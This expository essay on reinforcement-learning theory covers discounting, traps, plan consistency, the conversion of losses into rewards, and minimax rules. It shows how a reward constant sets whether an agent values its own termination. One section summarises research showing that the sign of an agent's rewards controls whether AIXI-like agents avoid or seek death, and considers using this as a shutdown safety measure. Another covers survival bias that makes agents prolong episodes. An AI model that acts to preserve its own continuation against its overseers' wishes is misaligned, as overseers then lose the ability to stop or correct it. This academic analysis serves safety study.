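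But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1, so choosing a very high γ to be safe is impractical. They recommend algorithms that use the average reward directly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) takes up their argument and keeps a running estimate of the average reward. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses average reward for agents whose task is to visit as many states as they can, including states beyond the horizon that a discount factor would impose.

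### Traps

A γ close to 1 makes the extra loss from learning small if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the bird pulls lever 3 for its first 100 steps and lever 1 from then on. Its regret, the expected total loss beyond that of the best policy, is 0.6 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰). This is about 0.38 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.006 at γ = 0.9999.

In heaven and hell, the agent cannot recover like this. Suppose the agent does not know whether it is in the original environment or in a mirror image where going left leads to hell. A policy that goes left first with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in the original and q in the mirror image. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least ½ in one of the environments, whatever γ is. Even with a different policy for each γ, the agent cannot bring its regret to zero in both environments as γ approaches 1. Hell is a *trap*, a situation that prevents regret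 from going to zero in this way.

An agent like AIXI, which considers every computable environment, must account for traps. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that no policy is *self-optimising* for this class, which would require its performance to approach the best possible in every environment. An agent can meet one of the weaker standards by entering a trap, because the best policy inside may be simple to follow even if the rewards are very low. Traps also occur in practice. Hutter gives the example of losing an arm, which no later action can undo.

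### Keeping to a plan

An agent that recalculates its best plan at every step may abandon an earlier plan without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter give an example from studies of human choices. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

*Hyperbolic* discounting produces this reversal. Suppose a reward n days away has weight 1/(1 + n). At first, the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55 and the $100 is worth 100. With a constant daily discount factor γ, the $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100 on both occasions, so the preference stays the same.

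Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that constant discounting is the only consistent scheme in which a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. If wₙ is the weight of a reward n steps away, a reward two steps away has w₂/w₁ times the weight of a reward one step away. One step later, the same two rewards are one and zero steps away, and the ratio is w₁/w₀. If these ratios differ, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards. The same argument applies at every distance, so each weight must be the previous one multiplied by the same constant, γ.

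Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose weights change with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights for the remaining steps are always the original weights multiplied by some constant. An agent can meet this condition by giving each step a permanent weight based on its date. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) therefore give consistent plans if k is the step's number counted from the start of the agent's life. Equal weights up to a fixed final step also give consistent plans, but someone then has to know when the agent's life will end. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only a small regret.

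Larger departures can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a single prize, worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. The agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it plans to wait and take ⅔. At the second step it can get ¾ by waiting once more, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never takes the prize. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits for two steps, takes ¾ and never changes its plan. Programs that play games like chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead, as the first agent does, but they seldom have this problem because few games reward delay so steadily.

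If an agent knows that its preferences will change, it can be worth accepting some loss now to commit itself to a plan. Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to show that a rational policy exists for such an agent.

### When a best policy exists

There are infinitely many policies, so there may not be one with the lowest expected total loss. Their expected losses could approach a value that no policy reaches. Discounting rules this out if there are finitely many actions and observations and the momentary losses are bounded.

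We start with a sequence of policies for the bird whose expected total losses approach the lowest possible limit. We can ignore randomised policies, because the expected loss of each is an average of the expected losses of deterministic policies. Since the bird has only three levers, infinitely many policies in the sequence must choose the same lever at the first step. We keep only those. Only six histories are possible after one step, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on which lever to choose after each one. Continuing in this way defines a lever for every history, and therefore a complete policy.

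For every n, infinitely many policies in the series agree with this new policy for the first n steps. The later steps have a combined weight of γⁿ, so the expected total losses of these policies differ from the new policy's by at most γⁿ. Since γⁿ approaches zero as n grows, the new policy's expected total loss equals the limit. Other weights also work if their sum is finite. Leike relies on the same assumptions to guarantee a best policy in every environment.

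The argument fails without discounting, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example of the one-off reward of 1 − 1/t. The construction, applied to the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100", "act at step 1,000" and so on, gives "never act", which earns nothing. Hutter had earlier used essentially the same example to show that "immortal agents are lazy". If the agent's life ends at step m, the best plan is to act at step m, so as m goes to infinity the agent never acts.

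With discounting, the agent maximises γᵗ(1 − 1/t), and waiting for ever is no longer best. Steps 10 and 11 tie as the best time to act when γ = 0.99, and steps 100 and 101 tie when γ = 0.9999. The best time is roughly 1/√(1 − γ), so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

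## Converting a loss into a reward

The bird has been minimising losses, while agents in several other examples maximised rewards. In an endless discounted interaction the two descriptions are interchangeable.

### The proof

Let the reward at each step be rₜ = 1 − ℓₜ, so that the bird gets 1 for seeds and 0 for no seeds. The total reward R_γ uses the same weights as the total loss:

R_γ(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ (1 − ℓₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ ℓₜ

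The weights add up to 1, so the first term is 1. The second is the total loss. Therefore

R_γ(h) = 1 − L_γ(h)

for every history h. Taking expected values on both sides, a policy's expected total reward is 1 minus its expected total loss, in any environment. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore the one with the highest expected reward.

Converting losses into rewards does not change regret. If L\* is the lowest expected total loss that any policy achieves, the highest expected total reward is 1 − L\*. A policy with expected total loss L falls short of the best reward by (1 − L\*) − (1 − L) = L − L\*, which is its regret in terms of losses. For example, a bird that always steps on lever 3 has an expected loss of 0.7 when the lowest possible is 0.1, and an expected reward of 0.3 when the highest possible is 0.9, so its regret is 0.6 in both cases.

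### Other scales

The same proof works for r = b − aℓ, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The total reward is then b − aL_γ. Suppose a trainer gives the bird 10 points for seeds and takes away 5 for no seeds, so that r = 10 − 15ℓ. The expected reward is 8.5 on lever 1, 2.5 on lever 2 and −0.5 on lever 3, so the levers rank in the same order as before. The regret for always using lever 3 is now 9, which is 15 times 0.6, because b cancels out of the regret and a multiplies it.

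Kosoy and Pathak (2026) simplify a proof in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* by dropping a constant from every reward. The constant comes from moving the origin of their coordinates, and it affects neither the regret nor the learner's choices. They can't ignore the scale of the rewards in the same way, and their upper bound on regret depends on the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards.

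The proof works only if every history has the same total weight, because the constant b is multiplied by that weight. This holds for endless discounted interactions and for interactions that always last the same number of steps. If some interactions end sooner than others, b has more weight in the longer ones and can change what the agent prefers. A constant can also affect how fast some algorithms learn, even when it doesn't change the best policy.

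The conversion can also change an agent's preferences if the agent maximises something other than expected total reward. Suppose it maximises the expected square root of its total reward. It then prefers a certain total of 0.4, whose square root is about 0.63, to an even chance of 0 or 1, whose average square root is 0.5. If we add 1 to every total, the choice is between a certain 1.4, whose square root is about 1.18, and an even chance of 1 or 2, whose average square root is about 1.21, so the agent now prefers the gamble. The conversion does preserve some other goals. For example, maximising the tenth percentile of total reward is the same as minimising the ninetieth percentile of total loss.

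### Changing only the sign

Finally, the agent must switch from minimising loss to maximising reward. A bird that receives r = 1 − ℓ but still minimises it will choose lever 3, the worst of the three.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study what happens when an agent confuses reward with punishment. They define the *dual* of an agent as one that acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. The dual of an environment gives −r wherever the original gives r. Suppose the record-keeping bird receives +1 for seeds and −1 for no seeds, and chooses levers using only these rewards. Its dual favours the lever with the worst record. In the dual environment, lever 1 gives −1 with probability 0.9, so the dual bird behaves there as the original bird does with the original levers. Its expected total reward is the negative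 of the original bird's. Alexander and Hutter prove that this holds for every agent and environment for which the expected total exists.

They apply this to a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The sum covers all computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward lies between −1 and 1, and it gives simpler environments more weight. K(μ) depends on the programming language. Given a suitable way of encoding histories, Alexander and Hutter show how to modify any language so that an environment and its dual always have shortest programs of the same length. Every program in the new language begins with the keyword POS or NEG, and NEG reverses the signs of the rewards.

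With such a language, an agent's dual scores −Υ(π), so the measure is symmetric about zero. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0. For example, a bird that always steps on lever 1 does well in some environments, but it does equally badly in their duals, which carry the same weight.

An agent with a negative score can still be competent, just as answering every question wrongly in a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as answering them all correctly. Alexander and Hutter therefore regard the absolute value of the score as an equally valid measure, which reflects how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme. Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could put the agent to good use by reversing the sign of its rewards. However, for at least one symmetric language, no program can always determine from an agent's description whether its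 score is positive or negative.

The totals in this measure are undiscounted, so subtracting 1 from the reward at every step of an endless interaction would send every total to minus infinity. Reversing the signs keeps the totals between −1 and 1. The weight that all histories share must therefore be finite.

### Guarding against the worst environment

Suppose the bird doesn't know which of several environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. It can judge each policy by its expected reward in the worst environment for that policy, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. This is the *maximin* rule. The corresponding rule for losses, *minimax*, chooses the policy with the smallest maximum expected loss. The rules agree because, for any policy,

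lowest expected R_γ = 1 − highest expected L_γ

where both sides range over the same environments. The conversion requires two changes of direction here, one for the agent and one for the environment. A bird that switched to losses but still looked at the lowest figure for each policy would be planning for the best environment instead of the worst.

In statistics, "loss" can also mean the shortfall from the best result achievable in the agent's actual environment, also called regret. Converting ℓ to 1 − ℓ shifts the scores by the same constant in every environment. Calculating regret subtracts a different number in each one, so it can change which policy has the best worst case.

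Suppose lever 2 is out of order and the bird must permanently choose lever 1 or lever 3. In environment A, as before, lever 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and lever 3 with probability 0.3. In environment B, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The best achievable reward is therefore 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B.

| | Always lever 3 | Always lever 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
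| Expected reward in B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Worst expected reward | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| Regret in A | 0.6 | 0 |
| Regret in B | 0 | 0.2 |
| Worst regret | 0.6 | **0.2** |
| Average reward at even odds | 0.35 | **0.55** |
| Average regret at even odds | 0.3 | **0.1** |

The maximin rule chooses lever 3, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.3. The minimax regret rule chooses lever 1, because its largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for lever 3. Converting the rewards to losses changes neither choice. The worst expected loss is 0.7 on lever 3 and 0.8 on lever 1, so minimax also chooses lever 3.

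A bird that gives A and B even odds chooses lever 1 whether it averages rewards or regrets. The best achievable rewards average 0.65, and each policy's average regret is 0.65 minus its average reward. With any other odds, the average of the best achievable rewards would still be the same for both policies, so it could not affect the choice.

The disagreement remains if the bird can choose its lever at random. It maximises its worst expected reward by choosing lever 1 with probability 1/8, which gives it 0.375 in both environments. It minimises its worst regret by choosing lever 1 with probability 3/4, which gives a regret of 0.15 in both.

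Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which are equivalent only in special cases. The main special case is when the best achievable reward is the same in every environment, because calculating regret then subtracts the same number everywhere. If lever 3 gave a reward with probability 0.9 in B, the best achievable reward would be 0.9 in both environments, and lever 3 would be best under both rules.

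### Wald and Savage

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the minimax rule for making decisions from data. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he had already used a loss function, which he called a weight function, in a 1939 paper. There he also proposed minimising the maximum expected loss when the statistician does not want to rely on prior probabilities. He later recast the problem as a game against Nature, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, drawing on the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

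Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls a decision correct if its loss is zero. One of his examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch without knowing what proportion of it is defective. Accepting has zero loss if the proportion is below some threshold, and rejecting has zero loss if it is above. Otherwise the loss grows with the distance from the threshold. Whatever the proportion, one of the two decisions has zero loss, so the loss equals the regret. The bird's loss is different, because even the best lever sometimes gives no seeds.

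Leonard Savage separated the two ideas in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), he proposed another way to formalise Wald's aim of choosing an action that works uniformly well. He called Wald's original rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of evidence.

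If one possible environment has a broken feeder that never releases seeds, every policy has a worst expected reward of 0, so the maximin rule ranks a bird that learns no higher than one that ignores its observations. The broken feeder does not affect minimax regret this way, because every policy has a regret of 0 there. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) points out that maximin can leave every rule tied for best, although minimax regret can also be uninformative if the goal is a quantile instead of an expected value.

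Manski prefers regret partly for this reason. Doctors who choose a treatment by the maximin rule make no use of the data from a randomised trial. In common trial designs, following the minimax regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result, much as the record-keeping bird favours the lever with the best record.

When an agent minimises its worst regret, adding an option that it does not choose can change its choice among the others, as Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose lever 2 is working again, and never pays in environment A but always pays in B. The best achievable reward in B rises from 0.4 to 1. The worst regret is now 0.6 on lever 3, 0.8 on lever 1 and 0.9 on lever 2, so the bird switches from lever 1 to lever 3. A bird that maximises its worst expected reward stays with lever 3 throughout, and one that treats A and B as equally likely stays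 with lever 1.

Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. Manski replies that such switches matter only if they make the agent worse off. If only one option minimises the maximum regret, no other option can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. This answers the charge that the rule wastes reward, but it doesn't explain why a lever the bird will never use should affect the bird's choice.

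Savage himself moved from worst-case rules towards personal probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day. An agent with a probability for every environment does not need to choose between worst-case reward and worst-case regret, but not everyone accepts that such probabilities are always available. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the choice of rule as still controversial.

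### The convention in infra-Bayesian work

Infra-Bayesian agents apply Wald's rule within each hypothesis. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the agents minimise their worst-case expected loss. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) instead use rewards between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis, which they call a model, assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations, and nature can choose any distribution from the set at each step. An action's score is its lowest expected reward over that set.

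They also define a regret, but it differs from Savage's. The benchmark is the model's maximin value, which is the highest worst-case reward that any action guarantees. Over T steps, an algorithm's regret against a model is the largest possible value of

T × (maximin value) − expected sum of rewards

in any environment the model allows. The benchmark is the same in all these environments, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best.

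Suppose that under one model, lever 1 can pay out with any probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and lever 3 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.4. Lever 3 gives the maximin value, 0.3. Always using lever 3 has a regret of 0, and always using lever 1 has a regret of 0.1 × T. Minimising this regret therefore favours lever 3, as the maximin rule does, whereas Savage's regret was lower for lever 1.

The result changes if A and B are two separate models. Each has its own benchmark, 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and the bird's regret against each is the same as Savage's regret. Kosoy and Pathak require an algorithm's regret to grow more slowly than T whichever hypothesis is true. A bird that settles on one lever from the start fails this test, since its regret grows in proportion to T in one of the environments. To pass, a bird has to try both levers and find out which environment it is in.

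Many other researchers measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this benchmark because the regret must grow exponentially with episode length in some environments where nature can choose in this way. Kosoy and Pathak describe the worst-case value as an easier target.

An agent can earn high rewards even if one of its models sets a low benchmark. More than one model can be true of the same environment, and an algorithm with low regret against all the true models must earn about as much as the highest of their benchmarks. If the bird considers both the broad model and the precise model of A, and A is the true environment, its average reward must approach 0.9, although the broad model alone would require only 0.3.

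## When adding a constant changes behaviour

Suppose the bird incurs a loss of 0.2 at each step and can leave the levers after one step or after ten. Without discounting, its total loss is 0.2 for one step and 2 for ten, so it should leave early. The conversion r = 1 − ℓ gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The total reward is then 0.8 for one step and 8 for ten, so a bird that maximises reward should stay. This conversion preserves the order of the policies in an endless interaction, but reverses it here.

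The cause is a hidden assumption about *termination*, the end of the interaction, after which no observations or losses arrive. Both sums stop when the bird leaves, which is equivalent to adding zero for every later step. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so the loss-minimising bird acts as if leaving brought seeds at every later step. Zero is also the lowest possible reward, so the reward-maximising bird acts as if leaving meant permanent hunger.

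### How the constant sets the value of the end

Let the reward be r = c − ℓ for some constant c, and suppose the interaction ends after n steps. With discounting, the weights of those steps add up to 1 − γⁿ. If L is the discounted loss over the n steps, the total reward is

c(1 − γⁿ) − L = c − (L + γⁿc)

The steps after the end would have had a combined weight of γⁿ, so the bracket is the total loss of an endless interaction in which every step after the end has a loss of c. Maximising the reward is the same as minimising that loss, so the choice of constant determines how bad it is for the interaction to be over.

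Suppose the bird can fly out of a window at any time. Lever 1 has an expected loss of 0.1 per step, so the bird stays if c is above 0.1 and leaves if it is below. A bird that has only lever 2 stays if c is above 0.5. If the bird would find seeds outside on 60 per cent of its tries, c should be 0.4, so the bird should stay for lever 1 but not for lever 2. Neither of the usual defaults, c = 0 for plain losses and c = 1 for r = 1 − ℓ, matches this bird's preferences.

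A designer can avoid the problem by scoring the missing steps and converting those scores along with the rest. In the opening example, a loss of 0 for each step after leaving becomes a reward of 1. Over ten steps, the bird that leaves after one step then gets 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, and the bird that stays gets 8. Leaving early is therefore best again.

### Missing probability as death

Hutter's AIXI has a built-in zero of this kind. It predicts its observations by mixing the predictions of many programs. Some of these programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next observations therefore form a *semimeasure*, which means they can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the remaining 0.03 belongs to no observation.

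In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure at each step as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends with an observation, so if no observation arrives, the agent never acts again. Semimeasures can represent any sequence of death risks in this way.

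Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same observation and reward for ever. Martin and his co-authors prove that the two models are equivalent if the reward in that state is zero. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment in which the missing probability leads to the death state. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by its probability. The death state adds only zeros to this sum, and everything else has the same probability in both environments, so every policy has the same value in both. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death had a reward of zero, even though its description includes no such reward.

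Suppose an agent knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death and at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids death, because death has value 0 and some other action has a higher value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses death, because every other action has a value below 0. A bird with r = −ℓ gets an average reward of −0.1 per step from lever 1. If it had a switch that killed it at once, it would use the switch, even though lever 1 gives it seeds nine times out of ten. Adding 1 to every reward would make it avoid the switch.

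Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards controls the agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into something more dangerous. Nobody would have to specify that level of competence in advance. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. The measure also depends on the agent modelling its end as missing probability. If the agent expected to keep receiving some observation after its shutdown, it would use the reward for that observation instead of zero.

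The effect of the constant also depends on how likely the agent thinks death is, and an agent like AIXI tends to become overconfident that it will survive. Suppose a hawk may be watching the levers and, if present, kills the bird with probability 0.1 at each step. The bird starts with even odds that the hawk is there. If the bird survives 20 steps, the odds fall to 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 to 1, a probability of about 0.11. The bird now estimates its risk at the next step as about 1.1 per cent, although the true risk is 10 per cent if the hawk exists. The bird cannot correct this estimate by experience, because the only evidence for the hawk would be its own death.

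Martin and his co-authors prove a general version of this. As AIXI survives, its belief in a risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the same environment with the risk removed. Its estimate of the chance of death goes to zero for the actions it takes, but its beliefs about other actions can stay the same. For example, if one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps learns nothing about the cliff and may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

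### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which death is possible but not certain. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and its reward is the number of the action it takes. Action 2 ends the interaction with probability ½, in which case the agent does not receive that step's reward. Successive steps have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a total of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 is still alive to collect its reward at the first step with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, and so on. Its expected total is

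2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔

so action 1 is better. If we subtract 3 from each reward, the rewards become −2 and −1. The total for action 1 is now −2 and the total for action 2 is −1 × ⅓ = −⅓, so action 2 is better.

The safe policy collects rewards with a total weight of 1, and the risky policy with an expected weight of only ⅓. Subtracting k from every reward therefore lowers the safe policy's value by k and the risky policy's by k/3. The two policies are equally good at k = ½, when the rewards are ½ and 1½, and the agent prefers the risky one for any larger k. An agent whose rewards are all positive can therefore prefer an even chance of death at every step, because positive rewards guarantee only that it avoids certain death.

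Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. A program that stops producing output has failed to predict the next observation, which is different from predicting that there won't be one. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. It values a policy with the *Choquet integral*, which for these sets gives the policy's worst-case expected value, as in the maximin rule.

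If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same result as death. In the perilous environment, the lowest reward is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 therefore counts on at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 whenever the original environment would have continued. Its value is 1 + ⅓ = 4⁄3, more than action 1 gives.

A further option goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. It rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, which removes the danger altogether. The three interpretations give these values:

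| Missing probability is | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 1, rewards less 3 | Always action 2, rewards less 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | **1** | 2⁄3 | −2 | **−1⁄3** |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | **4⁄3** | −2 | **−5⁄3** |
| Removed by rescaling | 1 | **2** | −2 | **−1** |

The constant changes the choice only if missing probability is interpreted as death. Under the other two interpretations every history is endless, so all policies give the constant the same weight. That doesn't make those interpretations better for an agent that can die, since under both it would choose the action that soon kills it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

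Reversing the signs of the rewards can also make the value of a policy harder to compute. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce a rising sequence of estimates that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. AIXI's initial probabilities have this property because running the program for longer reveals more ways to produce a given history. If the rewards are non-negative and include 0, each one can only raise the estimated value of a policy, so under the death interpretation the value is lower semicomputable too. With negated rewards, each one lowers the estimate instead, so the estimates approach the value from above, and in general no program can approach it from below.

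Losing this property matters less than it might seem, because the standard method of approximating AIXI needs only a weaker one. The stronger property can still help to prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, converges. If we interpret missing probability as ignorance, we can also keep the property when we change the sign, by first adding a constant that makes all the rewards non-negative.

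### Survival and termination bias

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that an implicit reward of zero had been distorting experiments on imitation learning. The experiments are now dated, but they clearly show the effect of adding a constant to the reward.

In *adversarial imitation learning*, a neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets a reward for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. With either one, the sum of rewards stops when the episode ends, so ending has a value of zero.

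Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example in which the positive reward leads the agent away from the expert's behaviour. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The agent can instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal. The backward step earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step again. Once the discriminator has finished learning, the first step earns about 0.30 and the last about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 in total and the detour about 1.06.

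In another test, they fixed D at 0.5 for every step, which made the reward a positive constant with no information about the expert. An agent trained with this reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, reached about a third of the expert's score. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant reward for every step teaches it to stay upright. With the positive reward, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

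Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by adding a terminal state that the agent enters after the last step and stays in. The discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the expert.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, distinguish *survival bias*, which comes from positive rewards, from *termination bias*, which comes from negative ones. They show how little patience survival bias requires. Suppose each expert step earns R and every other step earns nothing. An agent that is one step from the goal can take R and finish, or it can alternate between a wrong step and a right one for ever, which earns

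γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping is better if γ is above about 0.618, and researchers usually choose a γ close to 1.

They also tested a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Their agents had to complete tasks in five small grid worlds. In the first two, an episode could end only in success. In the other three, it could also end in failure, for example if the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in success, from three training runs per method.

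| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choice of four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative constant, no expert | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned score for the terminal state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with positive rewards almost never finished a task. In the empty room, agents given a constant negative reward always finished, even though that reward contained no information about the expert, because the goal was the only way out. When there were four doors, they tended to open the nearest one.

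Scoring the terminal state worked poorly when episodes could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues attribute this to using one terminal state for all endings, which gives success and failure the same score after the last step. However, they tested their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm from the original, and the neutral reward's lead over the negative one was small given that they used only three training runs. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the neutral formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the agent's clumsy steps, so agents often learn to end their episodes early.

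The bias can differ between programs meant to implement the same algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two test tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The paper reports results for three implementations of a standard adversarial algorithm. Two matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random when steps earned −1. The third succeeded when steps earned −1 and failed when they earned +1. A good score on a task of variable length may therefore show only that the program's bias happens to suit the task.

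A similar problem arises when a program learns rewards from people's preferences. People typically compare two short segments of behaviour of equal length, and the program looks for rewards whose sums explain their choices. Adding a constant to every reward changes both sums by the same amount, so the program cannot infer the constant from the comparisons. Yet the constant can determine whether the agent prefers to end an episode, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

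Without discounting, an agent that maximises total reward will go round a loop for ever if some loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will look for a way to end the episode. An experiment tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. It compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest learned score at each step, which adding a constant cannot affect. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better.

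Knox and colleagues recommend including segments in which the episode has already ended and each further step earns 0. These segments give the program information about the constant, but they did not completely remove the error in the team's tests. The training of chatbots such as ChatGPT largely avoided the problem by treating each reply as a separate one-step task, so that every task has the same length and the constant cancels.

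More recent experiments with simulated robots show that the value assigned to an ending can matter a lot. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained agents on two versions of the same walking tasks. In the first, only rewards before the robot's first fall counted. In the second, a fall subtracted 10 from the reward and the robot started again, with all later rewards still counting. They then tested both groups of agents for 10,000 steps in the second version. With one widely used algorithm, humanoid robots trained on the first version averaged 1.4 restarts and a reward of 6.2 per step, while those trained on the second averaged 163.5 restarts and 8.0 per step. Ordinary steps had positive rewards, so treating a fall as the end, with a value of zero, made the first group too cautious for the second version.

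### When a constant slows learning

In an endless interaction, adding a constant to every reward cannot change which policy is best, but it can change what an agent does while it learns. Suppose a bird starts with an estimate of 0 for each lever, always chooses the lever with the highest estimate, and updates each estimate to the lever's average reward. If we add 100 to every reward, the first lever it tries gets an estimate of at least 100, so the bird never tries the others. If we subtract 100, each lever's estimate falls below 0 once the bird tries it, so the bird tries all three.

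The effect is larger when actions have delayed consequences. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, usually without the factor 1 − γ. Adding c to every reward therefore adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. An agent whose rewards average 1 per step has an offset of 1/(1 − γ) in its values even if nobody has added a constant.

Consider again the cycle of three states in which the agent earns 3 on each lap. Let A be the state just before the payment and B the state just after it. Naik and colleagues give these values:

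| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 6.15 | 101.01 |
| Value of B | 3.93 | 98.99 |
| Offset, 1/(1 − γ) | 5 | 100 |
| Value of A minus the offset | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Value of B minus the offset | −1.07 | −1.01 |

The agent needs the difference between A and B to choose actions, and this difference is about 2 in both columns. With γ = 0.99, however, a 2 per cent error in the estimates is enough to hide it. Multiplying all the values by 1 − γ would not help, because it would shrink the difference and the offset by the same factor.

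Their solution, *reward centering*, subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the agent learns from it. They tested it with Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The task was to accept or reject jobs for a group of servers, with higher rewards for more important jobs. With γ = 0.999, the learned values in the states the agent visited late in training were about 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. When they shifted all the rewards by −8, −4, 4 or 8, ordinary Q-learning learned very differently each time, while the centred version hardly changed.

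Centering is safe only if the interaction never ends. Naik et al. give the example of an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every step earn 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

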